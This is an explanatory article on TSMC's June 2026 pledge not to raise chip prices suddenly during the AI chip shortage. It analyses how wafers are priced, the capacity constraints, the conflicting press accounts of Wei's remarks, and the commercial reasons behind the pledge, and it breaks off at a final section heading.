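# TSMC's June 2026 pledge to keep chip prices stable during the AI chip shortage

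## How TSMC sells chips, and why it could not meet demand in 2026

Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) is the world's largest foundry, a company that manufactures chips designed by other companies. Its factories make most of the processors that run artificial intelligence, and in 2026 demand for those processors far exceeded what it could produce. On 4 June its chairman and chief executive, C.C. Wei, told shareholders in Hsinchu, Taiwan, that TSMC still wanted to avoid sudden price increases like those of the memory-chip makers, the trade outlet All About Industries reported. The pledge's value to a buyer depends on how TSMC sets prices and how short of capacity it is, and outsiders can see little of either.

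### From a design to a data centre

Chip companies once commonly owned the factories that made their products. TSMC says it pioneered the "pure-play" foundry, which makes chips for other companies and sells none of its own design, in 1987. Designers such as Nvidia can use TSMC instead of paying for their own factory, or "fab", but they share its production capacity with their rivals. Customers based in North America provided 75% of TSMC's revenue in 2025, according to its management report for the fourth quarter (TSMC, 2026).

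A company such as Nvidia designs an AI accelerator, a processor specialised for the arithmetic of AI models, and sends the design to TSMC as data. TSMC prints it in layers onto a wafer, a 12-inch disc of silicon with room for a few dozen chips of that size. Each generation of manufacturing technology is called a node and is named after a size, such as 3nm or 2nm (N3 and N2 in TSMC's labels), with smaller numbers for newer generations. TSMC classes 7nm and newer nodes as advanced, and these brought in 79% of its wafer revenue in the third quarter of 2026, according to *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产* (郑, 2026), a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. The 3nm node alone accounted for 33%. TSMC uses its older, "mature" nodes for parts such as power-management chips and image sensors.

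When the processor leaves the wafer line, it still needs memory very close to it before it can be used. Advanced packaging joins the two. In CoWoS, TSMC's main packaging process for AI chips, the processor sits beside stacks of high-speed memory on a thin layer of wiring, forming one unit. Other companies, chiefly Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron, supply the memory. Wei said in October that TSMC was already mass-producing packages five times the area that a lithography machine can print in one exposure, and was developing versions of nine and fourteen times that area, according to *台积电法说会*, 张's account of TSMC's results call that month on the Chinese site Wallstreetcn. Server manufacturers build the packaged chips into machines, which cloud companies install in data centres.

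AMD sells accelerators much as Nvidia does, while Google designs its own with Broadcom and runs them in its own data centres. TechSoda's *TSMC Q1 Earnings* pointed out in April that whether cloud companies design their own chips or buy Nvidia's or AMD's, only TSMC can make them at scale and with the best yields (the share of chips on a wafer that work). A buyer who switches from Nvidia to a rival is therefore usually still waiting for space in TSMC's factories.

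### How a wafer gets its price

A foundry charges mainly by the wafer. TSMC publishes no price list and negotiates privately with each customer for each node, usually for the year ahead. Wccftech's *TSMC Estimated to Raise Advanced Chip Prices By Up to 10%*, relaying a Taiwanese newspaper, reported that TSMC had begun talks on supply contracts with the following year's prices in view. The reports of July 2026 fit the same schedule, with Li (2026), in *TSMC raises 2027 chip prices, giving Intel fresh pricing room*, describing increases planned for 2027. TSMC does not always keep to this schedule, though. According to Culpium's *TSMC Clients Handed Price Hikes Across All Advanced Nodes*, a newsletter report that relies on unnamed sources, some increases were due to take effect in the second half of 2026.

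An older study by the research firm SemiAnalysis of TSMC's agreements with seven large chip companies found that terms varied quite widely. Big buyers got volume pricing, some got earlier access to new technology, and contracts could include prepayments and capacity commitments, so the price per wafer is only part of the deal. In *TSMC's wafer pricing now $18,000 for a 3nm wafer*, Shilov reported a rumour that Apple alone pays per chip rather than per wafer. If that is true, and Apple pays only for chips that work, TSMC bears the cost of the defective ones.

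Every published TSMC price is therefore either a leak or an estimate. Leaks come from customers, each of whom knows only its own terms, which is presumably why the figures that reached Culpium conflicted. Estimates come from analysts, and the $18,000 in the title of Shilov's article is one of them. TechInsights' *TSMC Leading Edge Wafer Pricing and Corporate Outlook* (2026) is a more elaborate estimate, based on technical analysis, TSMC's filings and a model of manufacturing costs. TSMC seldom comments on reports about its prices, so a wrong number can circulate for a long time.

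A cruder method is to divide revenue by the number of wafers. TechCentral once did this and got $3,747 per wafer, a record at the time. The same calculation for the first quarter of 2026, using revenue of about $36 billion and the 4.3 million wafers that All About Industries reported, gives roughly $8,300. Most of the increase comes from changes in what TSMC sells rather than from higher prices. The average combines cheap mature wafers with expensive new ones and includes packaging income, so it rises whenever customers move to newer nodes, even if TSMC has not changed any prices.

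Gross margin is a more reliable figure because TSMC reports it every quarter. It is the share of revenue left after the direct cost of production, which for a foundry includes the cost of its expensive machines, spread over the years they are used. If a wafer sells for $10,000 and costs $4,000 to make, the gross margin is 60%. TSMC's was 67.7% in the second quarter of 2026. Higher prices raise gross margin, but so do fuller factories and lower production costs, so it is at best indirect evidence about prices.

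### The size of the shortage

In January 2026 an analyst asked TSMC's management whether a lack of electricity would hold back the building of AI data centres. Management replied that the large cloud companies had planned their power supply five or six years earlier, and that the main bottleneck was TSMC's own supply of wafers. Statementdog's *台積電 ADR (TSM) 2025 Q4 法說會逐字稿* summarizes the exchange.

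By June, Wei was blaming the shortage on more of the supply chain than before. "Customer demand has outstripped what we can supply," he told reporters after the shareholders' meeting, calling the year's growth insane. He also said that supply "restrictions are everywhere", and that the AI industry depended on memory, packaging, testing, cooling and power as well as processors. *TSMC says AI demand affecting supply* (Wang, 2026) has the fullest English account of these remarks. Wei expected supply and demand to balance eventually, reasoning that nobody in the supply chain wanted a third year of pain.

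On TSMC's July results call, Robert Sanders of Deutsche Bank said analysts were assuming that demand for 3nm and newer chips was 30% to 50% above what TSMC could supply, and asked whether the gap was in fact much larger (LSEG transcript, *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call*, 2026). Wei declined to give a number and said only that the gap was "very big", so the 30% to 50% range is the analysts' assumption rather than TSMC's figure.

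Nobody can observe demand directly, and customers who expect to receive less than they ask for have a reason to ask for more. Wei said on the same call that he believed every customer told him the truth, but "all the truth together is not a truth." TSMC marks the requests down to its own assessment, and it checks the progress of its customers' data centres so that chips do not end up in a warehouse. In October it said it had sent teams to the United States to look at construction and power supply. Even the demand in TSMC's own assessment exceeded supply, according to 박 (2026), in *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"…AI 투자 우려 반박[종합]*, a report for the Korean outlet inews24. Talk of scarcity helps both TSMC's share price and its bargaining position, but the company was also committing tens of billions of dollars on the basis of that assessment, so bluffing would have been expensive.

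The shortage affected only some kinds of chip. Wei said in July that among mature nodes, only the parts that AI data centres need were scarce, chiefly power-management chips and sensors, while demand from makers of consumer goods was weak. Demand for advanced chips had broadened beyond accelerators, because agentic AI, software that carries out multi-step tasks by itself, also needs more ordinary central processors, which are made on the same leading-edge lines.

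Packaging was, if anything, tighter than wafers. Wei said in July that TSMC's packaging capacity was so tight that "it limits my customers' growth". He welcomed a competing technology, Intel's EMIB-T, because customers who can get chips packaged elsewhere can buy more wafers from TSMC. Market leaders rarely welcome competition, so his remark is good evidence that the constraint was real. Test equipment had also run short.

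### Why more money did not mean more chips

TSMC could not build leading-edge factories fast enough to meet demand. Wei told analysts in April that a fab takes two to three years to build and another two to three to reach full output. In July he said that going from developing a technology to high-volume production takes more than five years, and five to seven for A14, the node after 2nm. By the April figures, TSMC would have decided between 2020 and 2022 to build a fab that reached full output in 2026, and ChatGPT appeared only at the end of 2022.

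The company did raise its spending sharply. Its capital expenditure, the money that goes into factories and machines, was $40.9 billion in 2025, and in January it planned to spend up to $56 billion in 2026, the investor site Longport reported. The low end of the January range was $52 billion. By the June meeting Wei expected spending to land near the top of the range, and when asked when it might level off, he said he did not know, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC chairman upbeat on growth outlook as stock surges over 150%* (2026). In July the company raised the range to $60–64 billion, with 70% to 80% of the money for advanced nodes and 10% to 20% for packaging, testing and related work. Wei attributed the increase to demand and to higher tool prices. Some of the extra $8 billion therefore buys the same machines at higher prices, though he did not say how much.

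Some measures work faster than a new building. TSMC has been converting 5nm equipment to 3nm production, shifting work between nodes and getting more wafers out of existing lines. Output rose from 3.3 million wafers in the first quarter of 2025 to about 4.3 million a year later, by All About Industries' figures, which is an increase of some 30%. Demand outran that as well. TSMC has also broken with its usual practice of adding no capacity to a node once that node has reached its planned size. The new 3nm fabs, with the dates that TSMC gave in October, are these:

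| 3nm fab | Planned start of volume production |
|---|---|
| Tainan, Taiwan | First half of 2027 |
| Arizona, second fab | Third quarter of 2027 |
| Tainan, a further fab announced in October | First half of 2028 |
| Japan, second fab | 2028 |

Annual capacity for the 2nm family should more than double in 2027. TSMC also plans 13 advanced-node and packaging fabs in Taiwan over the next several years and another five or six abroad. It bought a second large plot in Arizona, according to the minutes of its June meeting (TSMC, 2026), and in July it raised its planned investment there by $100 billion to $265 billion, without giving a timetable. None of this will help buyers soon, and All About Industries reported in June that customers had already booked the Arizona capacity to the end of 2027.

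TSMC's ability to keep to this schedule depends on its equipment suppliers, and its executives have not been entirely consistent about equipment supply. Wei said in June that TSMC was short of the machines that make advanced chips, and that the manufacturers blamed a lack of components from their own suppliers. Six weeks later the finance chief, Wendell Huang, told analysts that TSMC worked with its toolmakers well in advance and did not foresee "any bottlenecks to our capacity expansion plans". By October Huang acknowledged that equipment supply was tight. He said again that TSMC worked with its toolmakers in advance, but he left the assurance about bottlenecks out of his prepared remarks.

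The two positions are consistent if Huang meant the existing plan and Wei meant anything faster. TSMC could have secured the machines for its own schedule and still be unable to buy more at short notice. Neither man said this, but it is the most natural reading. Wei's version matters more to customers, because the existing plan already leaves demand unmet. In October TSMC raised its forecast for 2026 sales growth to 44% but left its capital budget unchanged (Focus Taiwan, *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged*, 2026). A shortage of tools would explain the unchanged budget, but so equally would the fact that only eleven weeks of the year remained.

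Wei's account of the gap had barely changed by October. He said it was still large and that he could not tell whether it would widen or narrow, because customers kept raising their requests while TSMC kept adding capacity. But the company expected supply to be tighter in 2027 than in 2026, 박 reported. Advanced capacity was still short of demand on 23 November, after Taiwan's premier had called in business leaders to calm worries about AI, according to DIGITIMES's *台積電喊話穩住AI供應鏈信心 先進半導體製程產能持續供不應求* (2026).

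## What Wei told shareholders about prices

At the shareholders' meeting on 4 June, someone asked Wei whether TSMC could raise its prices, as companies usually do when they cannot meet demand. He answered in a few half-joking sentences of Mandarin, then discussed the subject again with reporters after the meeting. Many news reports combined the two sets of remarks, but what he told shareholders was vaguer than what he told the press and, in one respect, stricter.

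### The answer in the meeting

Daily Sabah, a Turkish newspaper, printed the fullest English version of Wei's answer. Asked about higher prices, he said, "I'd like to do that ... we still need to make money." He added that TSMC did not want to raise prices suddenly, as memory companies do, because that was not sustainable, and said, "We're not that kind of company." A Reuters report in The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, also quoted Wei as saying he would "like to do that", but said TSMC would refrain from the abrupt increases that some memory firms had imposed.

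The Taiwanese magazine Money Weekly (2026), in *魏哲家大談記憶體*, quoted the second half of Wei's remarks in Mandarin. Wei said that TSMC regards its customers as partners and that, although it still has to make money, it should not suddenly do what the memory companies did. He described what they had done only by saying they had suddenly gone "like this" and sweeping his hand upwards. He added, "這樣不可長久啦" ("that can't last"), and then said he was not criticising anyone, which made the room laugh.

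The remark about partners probably belongs where Daily Sabah has an ellipsis. Leaving it out changes the meaning a little. The English version makes the need to make money sound like a reason for raising prices, while in the Mandarin Wei balances that need against the customer relationship.

Wei gave the shareholders no figure and did not quite promise anything. The Mandarin "不要" can mean "we don't want to" or "let's not", both of which are weaker than "we will not". His only qualification was "突然" ("suddenly"), which he used twice in one sentence. Taiwan's national news agency, the Central News Agency, listed "漲價策略" (literally "price-raising strategy") in its evening round-up of the subjects he covered, alongside the Arizona factories and staff bonuses. Its editors evidently took the exchange to be about how TSMC raises prices rather than whether it does.

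### What he told reporters afterwards

Wei was firmer with reporters. "I envy their 80% gross margins, but I would never do that," he said of memory makers, according to Reuters. In a longer account in the Taiwanese newspaper Liberty Times, *魏哲家：羨慕記憶體廠毛利率80％太甜了 台積電不會突然漲價* (洪, 2026), Wei called that margin "太甜了" ("too sweet") and unrealistic. He said TSMC would not suddenly raise prices fourfold, because it and its customers trust each other. TSMC would like to target 80% too, he said, but its real goal was to stay in business for the long term.

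*魏哲家：台積電要永續經營 不會像記憶體廠突然漲價* (Central News Agency, 2026) opens with the same statement that TSMC "不會" ("will not") suddenly raise prices "4倍" (fourfold) as the memory makers had. This was the closest Wei came that day to a pledge in the ordinary sense.

In the same conversation, Wei made his plainest statement that prices were going up. According to an English translation of Central News Agency's *TSMC's Wei* (2026), he said that TSMC wants to raise prices "and is working on it". He then pointed out that its gross margin had climbed from over 40% to over 50% and now exceeded 60%, and said that TSMC sets wafer prices to recover the value it deserves. Because this is a translation of reported speech, the exact wording is uncertain. Still, the sense agrees with what he had told the shareholders, and adds that TSMC was already acting on its wish to raise prices. The Reuters report in The Standard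 does not include the remark.

Reports differ on the size of the increase that Wei ruled out. Nikkei Asia's *TSMC “not afraid of competition” as CEO wishes Elon Musk good luck* has him rejecting "all of a sudden 400% hikes". A 400% increase makes a price five times what it was, whereas a fourfold price is a 300% increase, and the Chinese phrase could mean either. The difference doesn't matter to customers, because both are far larger than any increase TSMC was reported to be considering. Wei was using the number to describe the memory market, not to set a limit on TSMC's own increases.

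### How one answer produced opposite headlines

By the following day, news outlets had published conflicting accounts of what Wei said about prices. Morales (2026), in *TSMC CEO C.C. Wei says, ‘It will be a long time before …’*, reported for the hardware site Tom's Hardware that he had promised to keep them stable, while the Chinese technology outlet Kuai Keji reported that he had hinted at imminent increases. Other outlets' accounts fell between these two.

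| Outlet | Headline wording on prices | Part of the answer it used |
|---|---|---|
| Tom's Hardware (Morales) | "will keep prices stable, refrain from implementing price hikes" | The refusal, without "suddenly" |
| The Standard (Reuters) | "would like to hike prices" | The wish |
| Daily Sabah | "signals interest in higher chip prices" | The wish |
| Central News Agency | Will not suddenly raise prices like memory makers (translated) | The refusal, with "suddenly" |
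| DIGITIMES | Vouches for no reckless price rises (translated) | The refusal, with "recklessly" |
| Kuai Keji | Hints that price rises are imminent (translated) | The wish, plus supply-chain reports |

The error is in the Tom's Hardware headline. Reuters wrote that TSMC would "refrain from the abrupt price hikes" of some memory firms. The headline also uses "refrain" but omits "abrupt", so it describes a refusal to raise prices at all. The shared verb suggests that the headline was based on the Reuters report. Reuters, Nikkei Asia, Money Weekly and Liberty Times all quoted Wei that week, and he does not promise stable prices in any of their quotations.

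The Reuters-based headlines are accurate but of little use to a buyer, since almost any supplier would like to charge more. Kuai Keji's headline went further and called an increase "imminent", based on supply-chain reports that TSMC planned to raise 3nm prices by up to 15% in the second half of 2026. Those reports may well have been right, but that part of the headline did not come from Wei.

An outlet could also report both halves of Wei's remarks and still conclude that he had promised stable prices. *TSMC CEO sends blunt message to memory chip rivals*, an article by the financial site TheStreet published in the Miami Herald, reports that Wei would like to raise prices, but its last paragraphs describe his policy as "steady pricing". The comparison with memory probably explains this. Prices of DRAM, the standard type of computer memory, had risen about 90% in a single quarter, according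 to the same article. Next to that, a supplier that raises prices by 5% or 10% a year looks steady, so a journalist can comfortably call its prices stable, though a customer with a large wafer bill would be less likely to do so.

Chinese-language headlines were more accurate. The Central News Agency, Liberty Times and TechNews, a Taiwanese technology site, all kept the word "suddenly". DIGITIMES replaced it with "亂", which means recklessly or without good order. That wording is looser, but it still allows for a price increase that TSMC plans and announces in advance.

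### The finance chief's version

Huang spoke to the BBC about a week after the meeting. According to The Next Web's *TSMC does not rule out price rises*, he said inflation had raised TSMC's costs and that the company would not impose sudden "fourfold, fivefold" increases. He also said, "We reflect our value," and pointed to TSMC's technology and manufacturing scale.

The title of that article describes something Huang left unsaid. He announced no price increase, and the article does not quote him as saying that one was coming. But he is also TSMC's official spokesman, and he passed up an easy opportunity to tell an international audience that prices would stay the same.

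*台積電釋出新訊號 ! BBC曝 : 魏哲家想漲價、財務長1句話「點關鍵」* (自由時報 [Liberty Times], 2026) presented the interview to readers in Taiwan as a new signal. Part of this signal was Wei's wish to raise prices, which he had already stated publicly six days earlier. The newspaper gives his answer at the meeting as "當然會想漲價" ("of course we'd want to raise prices"), which makes it sound more like an offhand remark than a plan.

Huang also brought up TSMC's own costs when he answered questions about its prices. On 4 June Wei had talked about rising component prices mainly as a threat to the consumer electronics business. A supplier that passes on higher costs can say that it is neither acting suddenly nor taking advantage of anyone, so Huang's remark gave TSMC a way to raise prices without contradicting Wei.

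### The July results call

The public knows the June remarks only through excerpts that journalists selected and translated. The July version is better documented, because LSEG published a transcript of TSMC's 16 July results call that includes the full question and answer.

Gokul Hariharan of JPMorgan argued for charging more. He said a leading-edge foundry has fewer competitors than a memory maker, so it should be more profitable over the long term. He added that TSMC was no longer the most profitable chip manufacturer, so it presumably faced less pressure over its prices than a year earlier. Wei simplified this to a question about TSMC's pricing strategy and what gross margin it should have, and said, "The higher, the better, of course."

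Wei said that customers have to succeed and that TSMC did not want to squeeze them out of the market. TSMC does not suddenly raise its prices by "4x or 5x", he said, because customers could not survive that. "We earn our value," he added, and TSMC makes sure that its gross margin is "enough for our long-term sustaining expansion". He joked that he was jealous of the memory makers' margin, which had by then reached 86%, but would be happy with the digits reversed. TSMC's own margin was roughly 68%.

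Most of this repeats the June pledge to keep prices stable. The new part is a rule for how high prices should be: high enough for TSMC's margin to pay for expansion. The rule sets no upper limit, and it could justify an increase in any year when expansion becomes more expensive, as it did in 2026. Wei expected spending to keep growing.

Nobody on the call asked Wei directly whether prices would rise in 2027, and he did not say. Five days later, TechNews' *傳台積電 2027 年調漲晶圓代工價格！先進、成熟製程最高漲 10%* (2026) relayed a Nikkei report that TSMC had finished negotiating increases of up to 10% with its customers. If that is correct, the talks were probably well advanced when Wei spoke, and nothing he said is inconsistent with them. By then, English-language headlines also assumed an increase. PC Gamer's *TSMC admits it's 'jealous' of memory chipmakers' margins* described the company as "limiting its own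 price hike".

### Three ways to read the pledge

Customers have only Wei's words to rely on. *TSMC Shareholders' Meeting Resolutions* (TSMC, 2026), the company's official release of 4 June, says that shareholders acknowledged the 2025 accounts and approved changes to the articles of incorporation, but it does not mention prices. No one has reported a contract that binds TSMC to what Wei said. A customer who feels misled could complain to the company, but could hardly sue it over an answer to a shareholder's question.

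The statement can be read in three ways:

- (a) TSMC will not raise prices at all.
- (b) TSMC will not raise prices suddenly or several-fold.
- (c) TSMC will not use the shortage to raise prices.

Only the Tom's Hardware headline supports reading (a), no increase at all. Wei contradicted that reading in the opening words of his answer, and again when he told reporters that TSMC was working on higher prices.

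Reading (c), no exploiting of the shortage, is more attractive and may be close to what Wei wanted people to feel. His talk of partnership, trust and not squeezing customers supports it. The best evidence is a Chinese summary of the July call by TMTPost, a business news site, in which Wei says that TSMC will not suddenly and sharply change its prices just because supply is tight. But in the transcript, his answer on pricing does not mention tight supply, so the summariser seems to have added the motive. His talk of earning TSMC's value also counts against this reading, because a wafer is worth more to a customer who cannot get one elsewhere. Outsiders could hardly check the reading either, because they would have to know how much of a price increase reflected higher costs and how much reflected scarcity, which TSMC does not publish.

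The wording supports reading (b), that TSMC pledged not to raise prices suddenly or several-fold. Every direct quotation from both executives, in both languages, is consistent with this reading. Under it, a planned increase of 5% or 10% would not break the pledge.

The pledge leaves unclear whether TSMC could make a small price increase without warning. When Wei spoke to reporters, to the BBC and on the July call, he always described sudden increases as fourfold or fivefold. TSMC could avoid increases of that size and still surprise its customers with a 15% rise in the middle of a year. At the shareholder meeting itself, Wei gave no number and objected only to suddenness. By that standard, even a modest increase could break the pledge if it came without warning, so the timing of an increase matters to buyers as well as its size.

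## Why TSMC said it would hold back, and whether the reasons stand up

A company that cannot meet demand would normally raise its prices until some customers dropped out. TSMC had plenty of room to do so. Its revenue in the second quarter of 2026 was $40.2 billion, and the scarce advanced nodes made up 77% of its wafer sales. A 10% price increase on those wafers would have brought in roughly $3 billion more a quarter, almost all of it profit. If demand was 30% to 50% above supply, as analysts assumed, few wafers would have gone unsold at the higher price.

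Wei's reasons for forgoing the money predated the shareholders' meeting. TSMC's *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) records Huang telling analysts in January that pricing would remain "strategic, not opportunistic". TSMC's *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) records Wei saying in April that customers were partners and that TSMC did not change its prices dramatically. Between January and July the two men argued that customers have to succeed, that trust is slow to build, that TSMC wants lasting growth, and that its margin need only be enough to pay for expansion. These reasons explain TSMC's restraint towards some customers much better than towards others.

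### Customers have to succeed

A foundry sells nothing to the public, so it grows only if its customers do. On the April call Wei described their success as "our consideration, number one". TSMC had also just seen higher memory prices hurt its own market. Wei said on the same call that they had softened demand for PCs and smartphones, although the expensive phones that mostly use TSMC's chips were still selling well.

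The reason is weak for AI chips. Shilov estimates that a 3nm wafer costs $18,000. It holds a few dozen large processors, so each processor costs several hundred dollars before packaging, while data-centre accelerators sell for tens of thousands. Nvidia could easily afford to pay 50% more for its wafers. TSMC negotiates with each customer separately, so it could in principle charge the rich ones more without raising prices for the rest.

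Small designers have much less room to absorb higher prices. In November, Taiwanese chip designers began receiving notice that foundries would raise prices by 10% to more than 20% in 2027, according to TechSpot's *Wafer prices may climb up to 20% next year* (2026). Firms that could not pass the increase on stood to lose four to five percentage points of gross margin, and some were ready to drop products or leave markets. Wei said he wanted to avoid this kind of squeeze. But the products at risk are low-priced chips whose buyers resist paying more, and those chips did not cause the shortage.

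TSMC could reply that some AI chip customers are small too. When Jim Fontanelli of Arete Research asked in July whether TSMC was becoming too dependent on its five largest customers, Wei said he was not concerned, and that the industry had many new players. A wafer price that Nvidia can easily absorb might stop a start-up from making its first accelerator. TSMC also has an interest in keeping such companies in business, because a few very large buyers could bargain harder than many small ones. That motive is an inference that Wei's answer does not support.

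### Trust, and the five years it takes to leave

Wei said on the July call that choosing a foundry is "not buying milk from 7-Eleven", a phrase he borrowed from a customer. According to LSEG's transcript, he explained that a designer has to learn the technology, try it on test chips, prepare capacity with the foundry and then increase production, which takes about five years. In January he gave a slightly lower estimate of two or three years to prepare a design and one or two more to reach full production. TSMC benefits if customers believe the longer figure, but even three years is a long wait for a cheaper supplier.

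Economists call the danger to the customer a hold-up problem. The designer first spends money on work that is useful only with one foundry's process. The foundry can then raise its price almost to the point where starting again elsewhere would be cheaper. A designer that expects this will hesitate to commit or pay to keep a second foundry ready. A foundry known for not raising prices this way can win the work without writing every future price into a contract.

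The same five years also make customers easier to exploit. A chip designer that cannot switch manufacturers before 2031 has to pay whatever TSMC asks in 2027, as long as the designer can still sell its chips at a profit. Wei made the milk comparison to explain why he did not fear Samsung or Intel, and that reasoning supports charging more.

Whether restraint is profitable for TSMC depends on how it weighs money now against business later. In January the company expected revenue to grow by about 25% a year between 2024 and 2029. If it grew at that rate for five years from 2026, annual revenue would roughly triple. By a rough calculation that assumes a gross margin of two-thirds and discounts future earnings by 10% a year, losing 5% of its business in 2031 would cost TSMC about as much as a 6% price increase would earn it in 2026. For a foundry that expected no growth, losing the same share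 would cancel out an increase of only 2%. Growth therefore makes a good reputation about three times as valuable, which gave TSMC an unusually strong reason to protect its own.

Customers also get chances to leave more often than every five years. They have to redo much of their design work at each new node even if they stay, so that is the easiest time to switch foundries. Many were making that choice during the shortage. Wei said in July that customers' design work for the A14 node was running ahead of schedule, and 张 reported in October that more customers were taking part in its development than had for 2nm at the same stage. TSMC was therefore asking customers to commit to A14 while it negotiated their 2027 wafer prices. Wei did not make this connection himself, but it is the best argument for taking his talk of trust seriously.

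TSMC spoke of partnership, but in October supply-chain sources told DIGITIMES that it was asserting its bargaining power more and more openly (Chen, 2026, *TSMC's chipmaking edge strengthens C.C. Wei's hand*).

### Lasting growth, and a margin to pay for it

TSMC rejected shortage pricing most plainly in July, when reporters asked about the increases planned for 2027. 박 (2026) reported in *TSMC, 내년 반도체 생산가격 최대 10% 올린다* that the company declined to discuss its prices but said it based them on long-term customer value and strategy, not short-term market conditions. Wei had been less definite when he spoke to shareholders. The policy makes commercial sense because a factory has to earn back its cost over many years. If a foundry raised its prices in every shortage, customers would demand cuts in every slump, and neither the foundry nor its customers could plan.

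The reported terms for 2027 do not quite fit that statement. Customers who want more HPC capacity than they originally ordered will pay a premium of 10% to 15% on top of the ordinary increase, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC eyes price hikes of up to 25% on chip production services* (2026), which relays unnamed sources in Nikkei. A surcharge on extra wafers during a shortage is a scarcity price, even if it doesn't apply to the original order. The surcharge may also discourage customers from asking for more than they need, though nobody has reported that as TSMC's intention.

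Huang made the argument about margins in January. TSMC had spent $167 billion on factories and equipment in five years, and $30 billion on research. Building 2nm capacity cost substantially more than building the same amount of 3nm capacity, and A14 would cost even more. He thought TSMC could achieve a gross margin of 56% or higher "through the cycle", or on average over good and bad years, and that such returns would let it keep investing. In October Wei added that wafer prices vary with the technology and the place of production, according to 三立新聞網's *台積Q3法說／估全年營收成長44% 魏哲家曝晶圓定價* (2026). This is consistent with TSMC charging customers for the higher cost of its foreign factories.

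But TSMC was already well above this standard. Its gross margin in the second quarter was 67.7%. Its operations generated NT$783 billion in cash, which covered NT$496 billion of capital spending and NT$156 billion of dividends, so it didn't need to raise prices to pay for its 2026 expansion.

The need to fund expansion is a better argument for raising prices in 2027. 张 cited an average forecast of $75 billion for that year's capital spending and a UBS forecast of $90 billion. At the second-quarter rate, cash from operations would come to about $98 billion a year, which would not cover both UBS's forecast and the dividend. But TSMC's cash flow was growing, and it held $110 billion in cash and securities. Funding expansion can therefore justify a moderate price increase, though TSMC was in no danger of running short of cash.

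Huang also said in January that price increases over the previous few years had only just covered inflation in the cost of equipment, materials and labour. Profitability had improved, he said, because the factories were fuller and produced more wafers from the same lines. The shortage was therefore raising TSMC's profits by keeping its factories full, without any special increase in price. This better explains why the company could afford to hold back, especially as its margin rose from 59.9% for the whole of 2025 to 67.7% by the following summer.

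### Why memory prices moved faster

TSMC declined to raise its prices the way memory makers had. DRAM prices rose by about 90% in the first quarter of 2026 alone. The Miami Herald article noted that Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron each passed a market value of $1 trillion in May. Wei put memory makers' gross margin at 80% in June and 86% in July, and on the July call he spoke of price increases of "4x or 5x".

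Those figures are consistent. A company that makes a chip for $60 and sells it for $100 has a gross margin of 40%. If the price rises to $400 and the cost stays the same, the margin rises to 85%. TSMC started with a margin much higher than 40%, so it could have matched the memory makers' 86% by raising its prices to only about 2.3 times their original level.

Standard memory is easy to reprice because manufacturers build it to common specifications. A server company can use modules from Samsung, SK Hynix or Micron. It usually buys from more than one of them, often at short notice, and negotiates each purchase separately. A manufacturer that held its price down would achieve little, because traders could buy the cheap modules and resell them at the market price.

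TSMC makes Nvidia's processors to Nvidia's design, so the wafers have no other buyer. Nvidia's engineers have spent years learning to use TSMC's process, and the two companies usually settle the price a year ahead. Prices set this way rise slowly in a shortage and fall slowly in a slump. Memory makers don't have this protection, so they have to earn enough in good years to get through the years when prices collapse.

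This explains the speed of the memory increases better than their size. High-bandwidth memory, which is stacked and sits next to an AI processor, is much less interchangeable than an ordinary module, yet it earns several times more per wafer, according to the Miami Herald article. The three makers converted production lines to it, leaving less capacity for everything else, and Micron stopped selling memory to consumers altogether. Suppliers with few rivals and dependent customers can evidently charge a great deal if they choose to, and TSMC has fewer rivals than any memory maker. The way foundries sell wafers explains why TSMC's prices did not double in a few months, but not why TSMC wasn't aiming to double them over two or three years. Wei deserves some credit for that choice.

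### Rivals, governments and the next slump

Wei says in public that competition does not worry him. He told shareholders that TSMC had never lacked rivals, and when someone asked about Terafab, Elon Musk's planned giant chip factory, he answered "Best wishes to him", Focus Taiwan reported. But his account of how rivals affect TSMC's planning has changed. In April he said TSMC built capacity to meet customers' demand, not because of competitors. In July he said TSMC considers the competition every time it thinks about business, and added, "That's number one." Both answers were about capacity rather than prices.

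TSMC did have business to lose. Musk's companies had signed deals with Samsung, and Samsung was also making Nvidia's LPU, an AI chip that Nvidia gained through an acquisition. Keeping prices moderate could help TSMC hold on to other customers. Economists call it limit pricing when a dominant company charges less than it could so that rivals have less reason to enter the market. After the news of TSMC's 2027 increases, Li reported discussion of whether Intel and other chip companies would gain room to adjust their own prices. Limit pricing is meant to deny rivals that room. TSMC has never described its policy in these terms, so the motive is an inference.

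It is also an incomplete explanation. On the April call, Gokul Hariharan of JPMorgan suggested that customers had gone elsewhere mostly because TSMC's capacity was tight, and Wei did not dispute it. A lower price does not help a customer who cannot get wafers, and it makes the queue longer. More capacity keeps such customers, and TSMC has focused on adding it. In October Wei said that TSMC did not intend to leave business to others. According to 张, he also said TSMC was discussing whether it could use Terafab's capacity, on condition that TSMC ran the plant. If those talks succeed, a factory that might have competed with TSMC will make chips for TSMC instead.

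Political attention may also hold prices down, though this is more speculative. Three-quarters of TSMC's revenue comes from North American customers, so Washington would see a steep increase as a charge on American companies. American antitrust law generally lets a company charge what it likes if it won its position fairly. But the government can impose tariffs, which Wei listed among the risks for 2026, and it can do more to support Intel. In Taiwan, political pressure may favor higher prices. TSMC contributes roughly 25% of the island's tax revenue, based on figures in Focus Taiwan's report, and charging foreign customers more would increase that contribution.

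Wei has spoken publicly about the risk of a later glut, although neither executive gave it as a reason for holding prices down. In January he said he was "very nervous" about whether AI demand was real, because a careless investment of more than $50 billion would be a "big disaster". Most of the new capacity would arrive in 2028 and 2029. By July he expected strong demand until about 2029 or 2030 but could not say whether it would dip before then. Customers TSMC treated well in the shortage might be slower to cut their orders in a slump, and the Miami Herald article interprets Wei's policy as a bet on that kind of loyalty.

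Fear of a glut is an equally good reason to raise prices while chips are scarce, as the memory makers did. Holding prices down also makes a glut harder to predict, because customers order more than they would at a higher price. TSMC seems to rely on firmer protection than its customers' goodwill. Besides checking on their data centres, it sets each customer a credit limit and demands cash for any part of an order above it, according to a Chinese report that TechSpot relayed from unnamed industry sources. A customer that has paid in advance has a strong reason to take its chips.

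### Who keeps the difference

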